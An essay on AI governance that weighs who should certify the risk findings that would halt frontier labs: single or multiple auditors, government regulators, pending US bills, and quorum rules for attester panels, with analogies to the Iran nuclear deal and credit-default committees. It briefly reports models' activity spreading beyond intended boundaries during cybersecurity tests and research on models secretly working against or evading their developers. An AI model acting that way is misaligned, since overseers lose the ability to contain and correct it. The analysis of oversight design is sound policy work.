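Pressure on a lab's employees would be harder to detect. OpenAI fired three people in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. Whatever the reason for the firings, an auditor learns much less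 from staff who are afraid to talk.

Governments can also pressure a single auditor. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reported in September that David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, had publicly questioned METR's links to people and investors around Anthropic. METR takes no money from AI companies, but Britain's AI Security Institute is among its donors and the European AI Office pays it for technical help. An American administration that wanted a stop lifted could use this foreign funding to cast doubt on METR's independence.

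A single shared auditor might not have enough staff to do the work. METR needed about two and a half people to study one question at Anthropic. Repeating that study every quarter would permanently occupy seven or eight people for three labs, and about fifteen for the six companies that UA.News lists as signatories of the White House accord. METR's website names 25 technical staff. Business Standard reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said it struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised.

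Other thresholds would add to the auditor's workload. One evaluator said that testing responsibly for the ability to exploit unpublished software flaws would require buying information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Axios that public release is no longer the important barrier to harm. Some evaluators therefore want to test models during training, which would require a nearly constant presence at every lab. If the shared auditor in the example fell behind, its silence would trigger the default at all three labs at once.

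A shared auditor would also be an attractive target for thieves, since it would hold secrets from every member. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents in which attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. The tests also carry some risk, because an evaluator has to try to bring out the dangerous behaviour. OpenAI (2026) reported that its models' activity spread beyond the intended boundaries during cybersecurity tests by two outside partners.

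Finally, an auditor that writes the tests, keeps the data and controls resumption becomes very hard to replace. Alaga and Schuett recommend keeping some test questions and methods private so that developers can't train their models to pass. That secrecy would also make it hard for another organisation to check the auditor's work or take it over. METR has said it wants to build tests that other evaluators can use, but its successors may prefer to be indispensable. The contracts could require the auditor to keep a second organisation informed and ready to step in.

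### If there are several auditors

A critic of the 2023 scheme argued that a single auditor would never emerge. Auditing is profitable, so new firms would enter the market, and each lab would look for one respectable enough to satisfy the public but open to the lab's influence. The auditors would then have to agree on when to stop the labs, and might compete for clients by being less strict.

Anthropic's choice of its first embedded evaluator gives this argument some support. The company chose Accenture, a large consulting firm with which it already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. The White House accord also lets each company find its own auditor.

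So far, though, there is little sign of a profitable market. Most of the specialist evaluators are small nonprofits, and CNBC quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian as saying that the field still needs a viable business model. OpenAI's four assessors each have a separate focus, so they divide the work more than they compete for it. Apollo, for instance, examines whether models could secretly work against their developers, while Goodfire studies what happens inside them. The critic is probably right that the market won't settle on one auditor by itself, but the labs could still name one in their contracts, or a law could require it.

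Alaga and Schuett considered a variant in which different labs hire different auditors. An auditor that finds a failure informs either the other auditors or the other labs, and every lab stops. The labs no longer have to agree on one auditor, and different tests may reveal different dangers. But a common threshold is hard to set when every auditor runs its own tests, and a lab that is behind might use its auditor to force a stop and catch up.

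Suppose Lab C is a year behind the others and has hired an obliging auditor. Lab C is improving quickly, mostly by copying what Labs A and B have already done. Its auditor attributes the improvement to AI and signs a statement that the pace has doubled. All three labs must now stop. Lab C gives up some progress, but Labs A and B may lose their lead.

How much Lab C gains depends on what the stop allows. In the example, no lab may train a model that uses more computing power than its own largest one, so Lab C can't use the stop to build a model as big as Lab A's. If the contracts instead limited every lab to the size of the industry's largest model, Lab C could train larger models up to that limit, while Lab A could not train anything larger than it already has. Even under the stricter rule, Lab C could spend the summer improving its methods at the size it already has. The labs could let a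 second auditor check the finding before the others have to stop, but that would delay the response to a real danger.

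## The view that a public authority should sign

The main reason for giving signing authority to a government, or to evaluators it licenses, is that a law would also bind developers that haven't signed a contract. Lab D, the invented developer that never joined the other labs' deal, could train all summer because a contract binds only the companies that sign it.

A government can also insist on access. When Anthropic withheld a few items from METR as too sensitive, METR could only report that it had, whereas a regulator could fine a company for every day it refused. Unlike METR, officials also answer to voters, at least indirectly. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders calling for binding government safety standards and compulsory independent audits, because voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies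 will allow".

"Every developer" is an exaggeration, though, since an American law wouldn't stop a lab in China. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei wants to slow Chinese labs with controls on chip exports and limits on their remote use of data centres.

Third Way's *Check Before Launch* recommends considering two forms of public authority. An agency such as CAISI could test each model and sign the result itself. Or the agency could license private verifiers to test models and sign the results, and the agency would act on their reports. The American bills call these verifiers independent verification organizations. A verifier that finds a danger usually has no power to stop anything, so the effect of its report depends largely on what the agency or a court must do in response.

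### Amodei's proposals, from June to November

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposed regulating the most capable models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test them for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei left open whether an agency or authorised private bodies should do the testing.

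The company's own framework from the same month (Anthropic, 2026) describes the blocking power in more detail. It would let an agency act if a developer had not completed its reports, if its evaluator was unqualified, was not independent, or had too little time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could fine the developer, bar it from deploying further models until it fixed the problem, and in extreme cases restrict models already in use.

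Anthropic also lists ways to restrain the agency. One is to make it sue instead of issuing orders, except when danger is imminent. In that case it could take an emergency measure, which would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Another is to forbid the agency from acting on its own view of the risk. Combined with the fourth ground, this second restriction would come close to an attested trigger. If the paperwork was in order, an agency convinced that a model was dangerous could not act until the evaluator or the developer had stated in writing that it was.

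By October Anthropic was showing lawmakers a draft bill with a much narrower trigger. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The bill omits automated research, the fourth risk in the June framework, so Lab B's doubled pace of research would not justify a stop by itself. It would also rarely count as "imminent".

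Amodei's essay of 30 November goes further than the June proposal. It contains five principles for a law covering frontier developers:

1. Developers would assess risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally, as well as at release, and would report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test and audit the models, and regulators could block training and internal use as well as release.
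3. Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, much as banks admit supervisors.
4. A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance the next generation. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.
5. An agency would set capability thresholds, and could block a model that crossed one without matching improvements in safety.

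Diario TI points out that the essay gives no figures for the thresholds in the fifth principle, so the waiting period is the most concrete of the five principles. It limits how often a new model can help build its successor. If training took no time, a 60-day wait would allow about six rounds a year, a 90-day wait about four, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying out on itself about 26.

The waiting period ends after 60 or 90 days without anyone signing, so the developer may then use the model even if the agency was too busy to study it. Under the three labs' contract, by contrast, the labs stay stopped until somebody signs. The waiting period also needs a definition of "much more capable". A developer could avoid the wait by making a series of small improvements, unless the agency compared each model with the last one that went through the full waiting period.

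Some lawmakers consider all this too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. A permanent ban has no condition for lifting it, so nobody would need to certify that safeguards were adequate.

### What the American bills would do

*Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a draft by Obernolte and Trahan (2026), spells out how licensed verifiers would work. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million the year before. Each would have a year from the law's passage to hire a verifier licensed by CAISI, and would have to give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The developer could impose reasonable security rules, but the verifier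 would have to describe any serious limit on its access in its report.

The verifier's lead auditor would sign that report twice a year, certifying that it was accurate and that the verifier had no conflict of interest. The report covers whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, which the draft defines as the model's expected benefits outweighing its catastrophic risks. This is much harder to attest than a score above 2.0, because two honest verifiers could agree about the risks and still disagree about the benefits.

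Suppose Lab B's verifier decides on 26 April that the lab's safeguards, which it had earlier approved, are no longer adequate. The verifier has until 3 May to report this to CAISI. Lab B then has seven days to reply, enclosing the verifier's signed opinion on whether the lab's plans are good enough. By 24 May the lab must tell the verifier in writing what corrective action it has taken, "if any". Lab B could still be training at that point under the draft, whereas the three labs' contract would have stopped it three weeks earlier. CAISI's regulations could make corrective action compulsory in some circumstances, but the section on verifiers does not itself oblige a developer to follow its verifier's advice.

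Under the draft, an attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation per day and an injunction "ensuring compliance with the provisions of this section". Those provisions mostly concern hiring a verifier, giving it access, and filing and keeping reports. A verifier must refer a case to the attorney general when it sees an imminent catastrophic risk, but only if the risk comes from the developer's failure to comply with the section. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece supporting the draft, overstates these powers when it says that an attorney general can ask a court to block a product that a verifier finds too dangerous.

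The draft led to the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which would have an Under Secretary of Commerce license the verifiers. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that about five companies would fall into the bill's top tier and need ongoing assessment by a verifier. Companies in the tier below would need only an annual independent audit. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), Trahan outlined a revision on 19 November that would keep stricter state laws in force, but she had not published its text a week later.

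Two stronger proposals have since appeared. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with the revised FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, is the only one of the three that relies on government testers, and the only one with a Republican sponsor.

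| Proposal | Who tests | Whose decision counts | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June | An agency or authorised private bodies | The government's | Release |
| Amodei, November | An agency or licensed third parties | The regulator's | Release, training or internal use; also a 60 to 90 day wait before a much stronger model helps build the next |
| Great American AI Act draft | Licensed verifiers, who sign reports | A court's, if an attorney general sues | Breaches of the act |
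| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Licensed verifiers | The government's | Dangerous models, though with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Licensed verifiers | The regulator's | Release, until the regulator approves |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary's; CAISI's on growth limits | Release of models that seem unacceptably dangerous; growth in capabilities beyond set bounds |

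Only the SAFE AI Act would clearly cover the situation in the three-lab example, where the danger is the pace of research and no single model has failed a test. Under the act, CAISI could limit the growth of models' capabilities or the inputs used to develop them, and could require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated research. Most of these powers would begin only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. If capabilities are improving at twice their old rate, a developer would make as much progress in those 18 months as it used to make in three years.

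The proposals also differ in how a developer can object. Under the Great American AI Act draft, an attorney general must sue, so the developer can respond in court before facing any order. Anthropic's framework would give developers fast-tracked court review of any remedy the agency imposed. Companies can usually challenge a federal agency's order in court, and could presumably do so under the MONITOR and SAFE proposals. But a company that wanted to continue in the meantime would have to persuade a judge to suspend the order.

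One other bill, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), would let the Department of Homeland Security order an AI system slowed or shut down after a serious incident, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. An evaluation result could not trigger this power, because incidents count only if they happen outside structured testing. The July breach at Hugging Face, which prompted the bill, began inside a test, as Broadband Breakfast notes.

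None of these proposals was law by early December 2026. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Democrats take control of Congress in January, but that President Trump has favoured "self-policing" and resisted measures that might slow the industry. Some states have moved faster. Jonathan Tam reports in *United States* that Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028.

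### Government reviews that already exist

The US government already reviews some AI models before release without a statute. On 2 June 2026, Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary framework, and the leading companies agreed to it at the White House in August. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), developers can hand over a nearly finished model for up to 30 days before release, and a mixed group of administration officials reviews it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered. The benchmarks used for that decision may be classified, and the administration does not plan to publish the framework. Models whose weights anyone can download appear to be exempt.

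A government request can delay a release even when no law requires the company to comply. OpenAI planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 in the summer but restricted it to a small group of partners because the government asked. In July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress regards this as de facto government approval. It is a kind of release condition, but outsiders do not know what test GPT-5.6 had to pass or who judged that it had passed.

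The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission in 2025, commits the developers that sign it to having qualified outside evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks. A developer may skip this step if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one already assessed, or if the developer looked for evaluators early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody suitable. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty, but the shortage of evaluators doesn't hold up the release. When evaluators do test the model, the developer considers their findings but still judges for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

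Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and it can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that refuse, and they can contest the fine before the EU's Court of Justice. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which would be $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in turnover. Under the draft Great American AI Act, penalties for a single continuing violation would take more than four years to reach that amount.

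### Whether governments have the expertise

Few of the people able to evaluate frontier models work for governments. The Washington Examiner piece favours private verifiers over a better-funded CAISI. It argues that the necessary tests don't exist yet, and that several verifiers could try different methods while the government set the standard they had to meet. Anthropic also concedes in its framework that there is no mature network of independent evaluators yet. The framework would require developers to engage only one qualified evaluator at first, and Anthropic hopes that a government agency could eventually do the whole job.

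Licensing verifiers takes expertise too. Under the Great American AI Act draft, CAISI would have to judge whether each applicant's methods were adequate for every category of catastrophic risk, and revoke the licence if technology made them obsolete. An agency that couldn't run the tests itself might struggle to judge those methods. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. That is ten times the $10 million that ChinaTalk mentioned, though Congress would still have to provide the money. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the later bill for creating its Under Secretary in a single line of the definitions, then giving that person a long list of regulations to write.

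If an agency is too overstretched to evaluate a model on time, the effect on safety depends on whether the developer can release it anyway. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposal under which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them, and developers could release them if CAISI missed its deadline. How well such a rule worked would depend on whether CAISI had enough staff. Congress could instead require developers to wait for the evaluation, which would give them a strong interest in seeing the agency properly funded, but also in hurrying it.

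### Whether the regulator itself can be trusted

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objected to Amodei's November essay on the day it appeared. According to the summary in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he called the regulator the plan's single point of failure. He complained that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expected the incumbents to write the rules and shut out competitors.

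The first complaint is a little unfair. Amodei asked in June for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and Anthropic's framework would require the agency to treat equally capable models alike. The November essay also calls for regulators to follow clear procedures before blocking anything, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The spending and revenue thresholds exempt most small companies. But large companies have more influence over the rules, and the exemption does little for a small company that hopes to become large.

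The American bills would not remove political pressure. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the director of CAISI under the June draft and the Under Secretary under the FRONTIER Act. A president who wanted a favoured company's model released would need to persuade only the Commerce Secretary.

Private verifiers offer only partial insulation from political pressure, because the director could revoke a verifier's licence on several specific grounds or on "any other findings" that it cannot do the job. A verifier that feared losing its licence over an unwelcome report might soften it. Making the agency go to court, as Anthropic suggests, protects developers against a politically motivated stop, but it doesn't prevent a politically motivated decision to leave a dangerous model alone, since a court can't easily force an unwilling agency to sue.

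Secrecy makes both kinds of abuse harder to detect. Nolan reports that Trahan has argued that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Evaluators have good reason to hide test questions, and some biological and cyber tests would be dangerous to publish. But those reasons don't apply to the threshold, the signer's name or the date of the decision, which an agency could publish while keeping its questions classified.

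### Verifiers that need customers

Under the draft Great American AI Act, a developer hires its own verifier, so it can choose an undemanding one. FAI's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best* argues that competition among verifiers is a strength because developers will avoid slow, incompetent or expensive ones. But a developer may also find a thorough verifier slow and expensive. FAI answers that a verifier would lose its licence for biased or shoddy work.

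That threat is real, because the draft requires CAISI to revoke the licence if models the verifier approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards. But the draft would also make a licensed verifier immune from nearly all claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it had audited, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. The immunity would not cover a developer's claim for money lost to a false alarm, because no catastrophe would have happened. A verifier would therefore face more legal risk from wrongly objecting to a model than from wrongly approving it. Congress could extend the immunity to honest false alarms.

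Anthropic's framework proposes a more direct remedy for what it calls "evaluator shopping". Agencies could rate evaluators on their rigour and assign highly rated ones to developers at random, especially when the stakes are high. Verifiers would then gain no customers by being lenient. Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that audits and risk reports will have much effect unless somebody explains what happens after a bad one. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and kept a separate policy for its real decisions, and he expects that less careful companies could easily game a reporting requirement.

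### Iran's nuclear deal as a precedent

The 2015 Iran nuclear agreement is a well-documented case, though only an analogy, of an inspectorate's report triggering a major promise. That July, Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The relief would begin when the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported that Iran had completed a list of physical steps. Iran had to cut its installed centrifuges, which enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,100, reduce its stock of enriched uranium to 300 kilograms, and fill the core of its Arak reactor with concrete.

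The American and European governments prepared the legal documents for lifting sanctions in October 2015, before Iran had completed the required nuclear steps. On 16 January 2016 the IAEA reported that Iran had completed the steps. The United States and the EU lifted their nuclear-related sanctions the same day, and the UN's earlier sanctions resolutions ended when the Security Council received the report.

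On 8 May 2018 Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments. He objected mainly to the terms, including limits that would expire and the lack of any on ballistic missiles. An American law required the president to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying and that the sanctions relief was proportionate to what Iran had done. Trump had already declined to certify this in October 2017, and his formal reason was that the relief was not proportionate. The United States had restored its sanctions by November 2018, and Iran began to exceed the agreed limits in mid-2019.

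So governments can agree to let an outside technical report decide when they must give up something valuable, and can act on it within a day. The case provides little evidence about whether an AI evaluator could write such a report, because the inspectors counted centrifuges and weighed uranium, whereas METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up varied widely with the method. The United States left the agreement in 2018, but this was not a failure of the inspectors' signature, which had never obliged the country to stay. No court could make it stay either.

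The roles in the Iran deal also differ from those in the American AI bills. In the Iran deal, governments made the promise, and the inspectorate belonged to none of them. Under the bills, companies would be bound, and one government would license the verifiers and decide whether to act on their reports. The nearest equivalent to the 2018 withdrawal would be an administration that stopped enforcing the law, or a Congress that let it lapse. The verifier section of the Great American AI Act draft would expire after three years, and developers would have up to a year before they had to hire a verifier.

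The Iran deal had a separate rule for restoring UN sanctions that did not depend on the inspectors. Any participant could complain of a serious breach, and the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that vote, so they would return if the Council deadlocked. The United States tried to use the rule in 2020, but most of the Council held that it had lost the right by leaving the deal. Britain, France and Germany used it in August 2025, and the UN sanctions returned a month later over Russian and Chinese objections.

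## The view that several parties should have to sign

The Iran deal let a single country with a veto bring back UN sanctions. If one attester can trigger a stop, that attester has similar power. Supporters of a panel would name several attesters and require a quorum, so that nobody could start or block a costly stop alone.

A panel of five might include a nonprofit evaluator, an American agency, a foreign agency, a university group and a commercial audit firm. A donor could pressure the nonprofit, the White House could pressure the American agency, and a big client could pressure the audit firm, but few people could pressure three of the five at once.

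A panel is also less likely to miss a deadline. If each attester has a 20 percent chance of being late, a contract with one attester has a 20 percent chance of falling back on its default. If the contract requires three of five attesters, that chance drops to about 6 percent. The quorum can't be too high, though, because requiring four of the five raises the chance to 26 percent, which is worse than relying on a single attester.

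Publishing a split vote, such as 3 to 2, would also reveal disagreement to readers that a single signature hides.

### How a quorum reduces error

Suppose each of five attesters reaches the wrong answer 10 percent of the time, their mistakes are unrelated, and an answer counts once three of them have signed it. The panel is then wrong only when at least three attesters are wrong at once. The parties could enforce the three-signature rule in software by splitting a cryptographic key among the attesters.

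The chance that three particular attesters are wrong and the other two are right is 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.00081. There are ten ways to choose the three, so the chance that exactly three are wrong is 0.0081. The chance that exactly four are wrong is 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9, or 0.00045, and the chance that all five are wrong is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. The total is 0.00856, so the majority is wrong 0.86 percent of the time, less than a tenth as often as one attester alone.

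That figure depends heavily on the assumption that the mistakes are unrelated. Five attesters who run the same tests, or read the same redacted report, will often be wrong together.

Suppose instead that half of each attester's 10 percent error rate comes from a shared cause. Five percent of the time, something misleads all five attesters at once, so the majority is wrong. In the other 95 percent of cases, each attester errs independently at some rate q. Each attester's total error rate is still 10 percent, so 0.05 + 0.95q = 0.10, and q is about 0.053. Using that rate in the earlier calculation gives a majority error of about 0.0013. The overall chance of a wrong majority is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0013, or about 5.1 percent, which is about six times the chance when all errors are independent.

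Adding attesters who share a cause of error barely helps. Nine attesters with the same shared cause, deciding by a majority of five, would still be wrong 5.0 percent of the time, while three with unrelated errors, deciding by a majority of two, would be wrong only 2.8 percent of the time. If the five could cut the shared part of their error from 5 percent to 1 percent, with each still wrong 10 percent of the time, the majority's error would fall to 1.6 percent. So a developer that offers to add attesters but gives them all the same data is offering little.

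In METR's study, the estimate of Anthropic's speed-up depended heavily on the method of calculation, which suggests that attesters could make the same errors if they used the same method. Five attesters who all used Anthropic's index would probably agree with each other, but their agreement would be weak evidence that the index was right. Test questions that had leaked into a model's training data would mislead them all in the same way.

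The attesters could reduce this risk by choosing their methods separately, before they see any results. The contract would still need to define what they are all measuring, such as a lab's yearly progress relative to a baseline. If each attester submits a number, comparing the median with 2.0 is the same as a 3-of-5 vote, and comparing the second-highest number is the same as a 2-of-5 vote.

Five independent studies on the scale of METR's, at each of three labs, would need nearly forty people, more than METR's whole technical staff. *An International Consortium for AI Risk Evaluations*, a 2023 proposal to bring developers and evaluators into one body, lists among the field's problems both a limited diversity of evaluators and a poor allocation of effort. Fixing the second could worsen the first, because a consortium that stopped evaluators from duplicating each other's work could also leave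 them with the same blind spots.

### Stopping and resuming may need different quorums

Attesters may make honest mistakes, but somebody may also capture some of them through bribes or threats. If k of n attesters must sign to stop the labs, k captured attesters can force a false stop, and n − k + 1 can block a warranted one by leaving fewer than k honest attesters. These two numbers add up to n + 1, so with a fixed panel, raising k makes it harder to force a false stop but easier to block a warranted one.

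The table shows the choice for five attesters who are each wrong 10 percent of the time, with unrelated errors. It assumes that training continues if the quorum doesn't sign.

| Signatures needed to stop | Captured attesters who can force a false stop | Captured attesters who can block a real stop | False stops through honest error | Dangers missed through honest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
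| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.05% | 8.1% |

The best argument for requiring two of five signatures instead of three is that the labs may appoint most of the panel. Suppose Labs A, B and C each name one attester and agree on two neutral ones. If a stop requires three signatures, the labs' nominees can block it by refusing to sign, even if both neutral attesters sign. With a two-signature rule, the neutral attesters could stop the labs by themselves, but so could the nominees of two labs that wanted to halt the leader.

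False alarms are the main argument against requiring only two of five signatures. If the panel measures three labs every quarter, it will order at least one false stop in 22.5 percent of quarters, or nearly one a year. Requiring three signatures lowers that to 2.5 percent of quarters. Few companies would accept the lower quorum if each stop lasted for months. They might accept it if two signatures triggered only a two-week hold and a third were needed to extend it.

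Requiring two signatures instead of three does almost nothing about shared errors, because one bad test can hide a danger from all five attesters. With the shared cause described above, a 2-of-5 panel would still miss 5.0 percent of dangers.

The default when nobody signs can also change the quorum unintentionally. The three labs' contract requires them to stop if nobody signs a statement about their pace. If clearing them takes four of five signatures, any two attesters can cause a stop by refusing to sign, even if the contract elsewhere requires three signatures for a stop.

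Errors have different consequences when the panel is deciding whether the labs can resume. The labs lose more time if it wrongly refuses, and restart with inadequate safeguards if it wrongly approves. On the same assumptions, a 4-of-5 rule for resuming would wrongly approve inadequate safeguards 0.05 percent of the time and wrongly reject adequate ones 8.1 percent of the time.

Requiring four attesters to agree before work resumes would also prevent repeated stops over the same question. If two attesters could stop the companies and three could restart them, the two who lost the vote could immediately order another stop. When four must agree, at most one attester still objects, too few to order another stop. However, two stubborn or captured attesters could keep three companies waiting indefinitely, so the contract might lower the requirement to three after, say, 90 days. Someone who worries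 more about needless halts would require three for both decisions from the start.

### Replication, rotation, challenges and public logs

A panel can also rely less on each signer by checking the work behind the signature. The cheapest way is to have a second team repeat part of the analysis from the raw data without seeing the first team's answer. At METR's pace of eleven weeks per study, a full replication would miss the 30-day deadline in the three labs' contract. The second team could instead repeat a random sample of the work, or do a replication only when the estimate is close to the threshold.

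Rotation limits how long a developer has to win over any one attester. It also discards knowledge, which is a serious loss when a team needs weeks to understand how a company works. Replacing one or two members at a time would keep some of that knowledge.

A challenge period gives named parties a fixed time to object before an attestation takes effect. In 2025, the derivatives industry proposed one for lists of the bonds its contracts refer to. The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *DC Rules* (2025) page describes an administrator who would draw up the lists from set criteria, without a legal review of each bond. A trader could then challenge an entry, and some challenges would lead to a full review. Most entries would therefore need very little work.

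The same device would suit a release condition in AI, because a developer does no harm by waiting another two weeks. For a stop condition, the labs should stop first and object afterwards, as the three labs' appeal clause requires. Challengers also need evidence, and most outsiders would have none. The right to challenge would be more useful to embedded evaluators, or to attesters who were outvoted.

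The web's certificate system is also only an analogy, but it shows what a public log can add. A browser accepts a website as genuine because one of many companies, called certificate authorities, has signed a statement about who runs it. In July 2011 an intruder broke into one of these companies, the Dutch firm DigiNotar, and issued more than 500 false certificates. Somebody used one for Google to spy on roughly 300,000 people, most of them in Iran. DigiNotar found the break-in within weeks but didn't tell the public, and an Iranian user discovered the false Google certificate at the end of August.

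Google engineers then designed public logs that nobody can secretly edit. The software computes one fingerprint from all the entries, so altering or deleting an old entry changes the fingerprint. Since 2018, Google's Chrome browser has rejected new certificates without proof that they were logged.

AI attesters could log every signed statement, including each finding that a lab is below the threshold, along with a fingerprint of the sealed evidence. An attester could no longer tell the labs one thing and a regulator another, or replace an awkward result later. But a log can't show that an attestation is correct. Google could recognise a false certificate because it knew which ones it had ordered, whereas hardly anyone outside Lab B would know how fast it was really progressing.

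### The committees that decide when a borrower has defaulted

The most experienced panels of this kind are in finance. A credit default swap works like insurance on a loan. The seller pays the buyer if the borrower suffers a "credit event", such as bankruptcy or a forced restructuring of its debts. Since 2009, five regional Determinations Committees have decided whether a credit event has occurred, and their decision applies to every standard contract on that borrower. They are a useful analogy for AI mainly because their members trade the contracts they rule on.

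Eight banks and three investment firms vote in most regions, according to DC Administration Services' *DC Secretary Announces Annual Determinations Committees Outcome* (2026). Either answer to a question about a credit event needs 80 percent of the votes, which means nine of the eleven. ISDA (2012), the industry's trade association, presented this threshold as a safeguard against either the buyers or the sellers of protection.

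If neither answer gets 80 percent, the question goes to three outside reviewers. Three of the eleven members can block a decision, but blocking it doesn't get them the outcome they want, because there is no default. An AI contract could likewise send a deadlocked panel's question to new attesters instead of automatically continuing or stopping.

*CDS market revamp aims to fix the (de)faults* gives the case for letting interested parties vote. Every contract has a buyer and a seller, so a committee of large traders will almost always hear both sides, and the committees publish how each member voted. But AI developers might all want the same answer. In the three-lab example, a lab profits from a stop only if it is behind.

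In 2016 the committees began requiring members to adopt written conflict-of-interest policies and to send delegates who were sufficiently independent of the trading desks. ISDA's *The Function, Governance and Membership of the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees* (2024), a review by an outside law firm, found these rules weak. Delegates may know how much their firm stands to win or lose, the firm's traders may lobby them, and nobody outside the firm checks compliance. A member can't withdraw because of a conflict of interest unless it or an affiliate is the borrower in question. Many members told the reviewers that they followed stricter standards.

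The reviewers considered conflicts of interest the greatest risk to the process, although they found broad agreement that the committees usually reach the right answer. Some people told them that members were reluctant to cast a minority vote because other traders then accused them of voting for their own profit. This reluctance is another way for errors to become shared, and AI attesters could avoid some of it by signing before they learn how the others voted.

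The reviewers suggested adding three independent members, perhaps retired judges, who could block a decision by voting together. This would not have worked on most of the committees, which then had twelve voting members, because those twelve would have made up exactly 80 percent of a committee of fifteen and could still have passed a decision alone. It would work with today's eleven members, who would make up only 79 percent of a committee of fourteen.

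They opposed letting a single law firm decide everything because it would give one body too much influence, especially if its decisions could not be appealed. The regulators they interviewed preferred to send all questions about credit events to an independent panel. The reviewers wanted to give such a panel a smaller role first and see how it performed.

### A split vote and its appeal

In October 2025 the European committee had to decide whether the packaging company Ardagh had undergone a restructuring. Enough creditors had agreed to the deal to bind the rest, but some conditions had not yet been met. The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Determinations Committee Decision* (2025) records four yes votes and seven no votes. The banks split evenly and all three investment firms voted no. The committee withdrew the question in November, voted again and split the same way.

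Three outside reviewers unanimously voted yes in December. Under a simple majority rule, the committee's majority vote for no would have stood. Arnold (2025), whose firm represented the winning side, estimates in *Important Guidance On Restructuring Credit Event Triggers Under ISDA Definitions* that the ruling affected more than $3.5 billion of contracts, before netting off opposing positions. The published votes don't show what each committee member stood to gain, so outsiders can't tell whether the majority voted in its own interest or read the contract differently.

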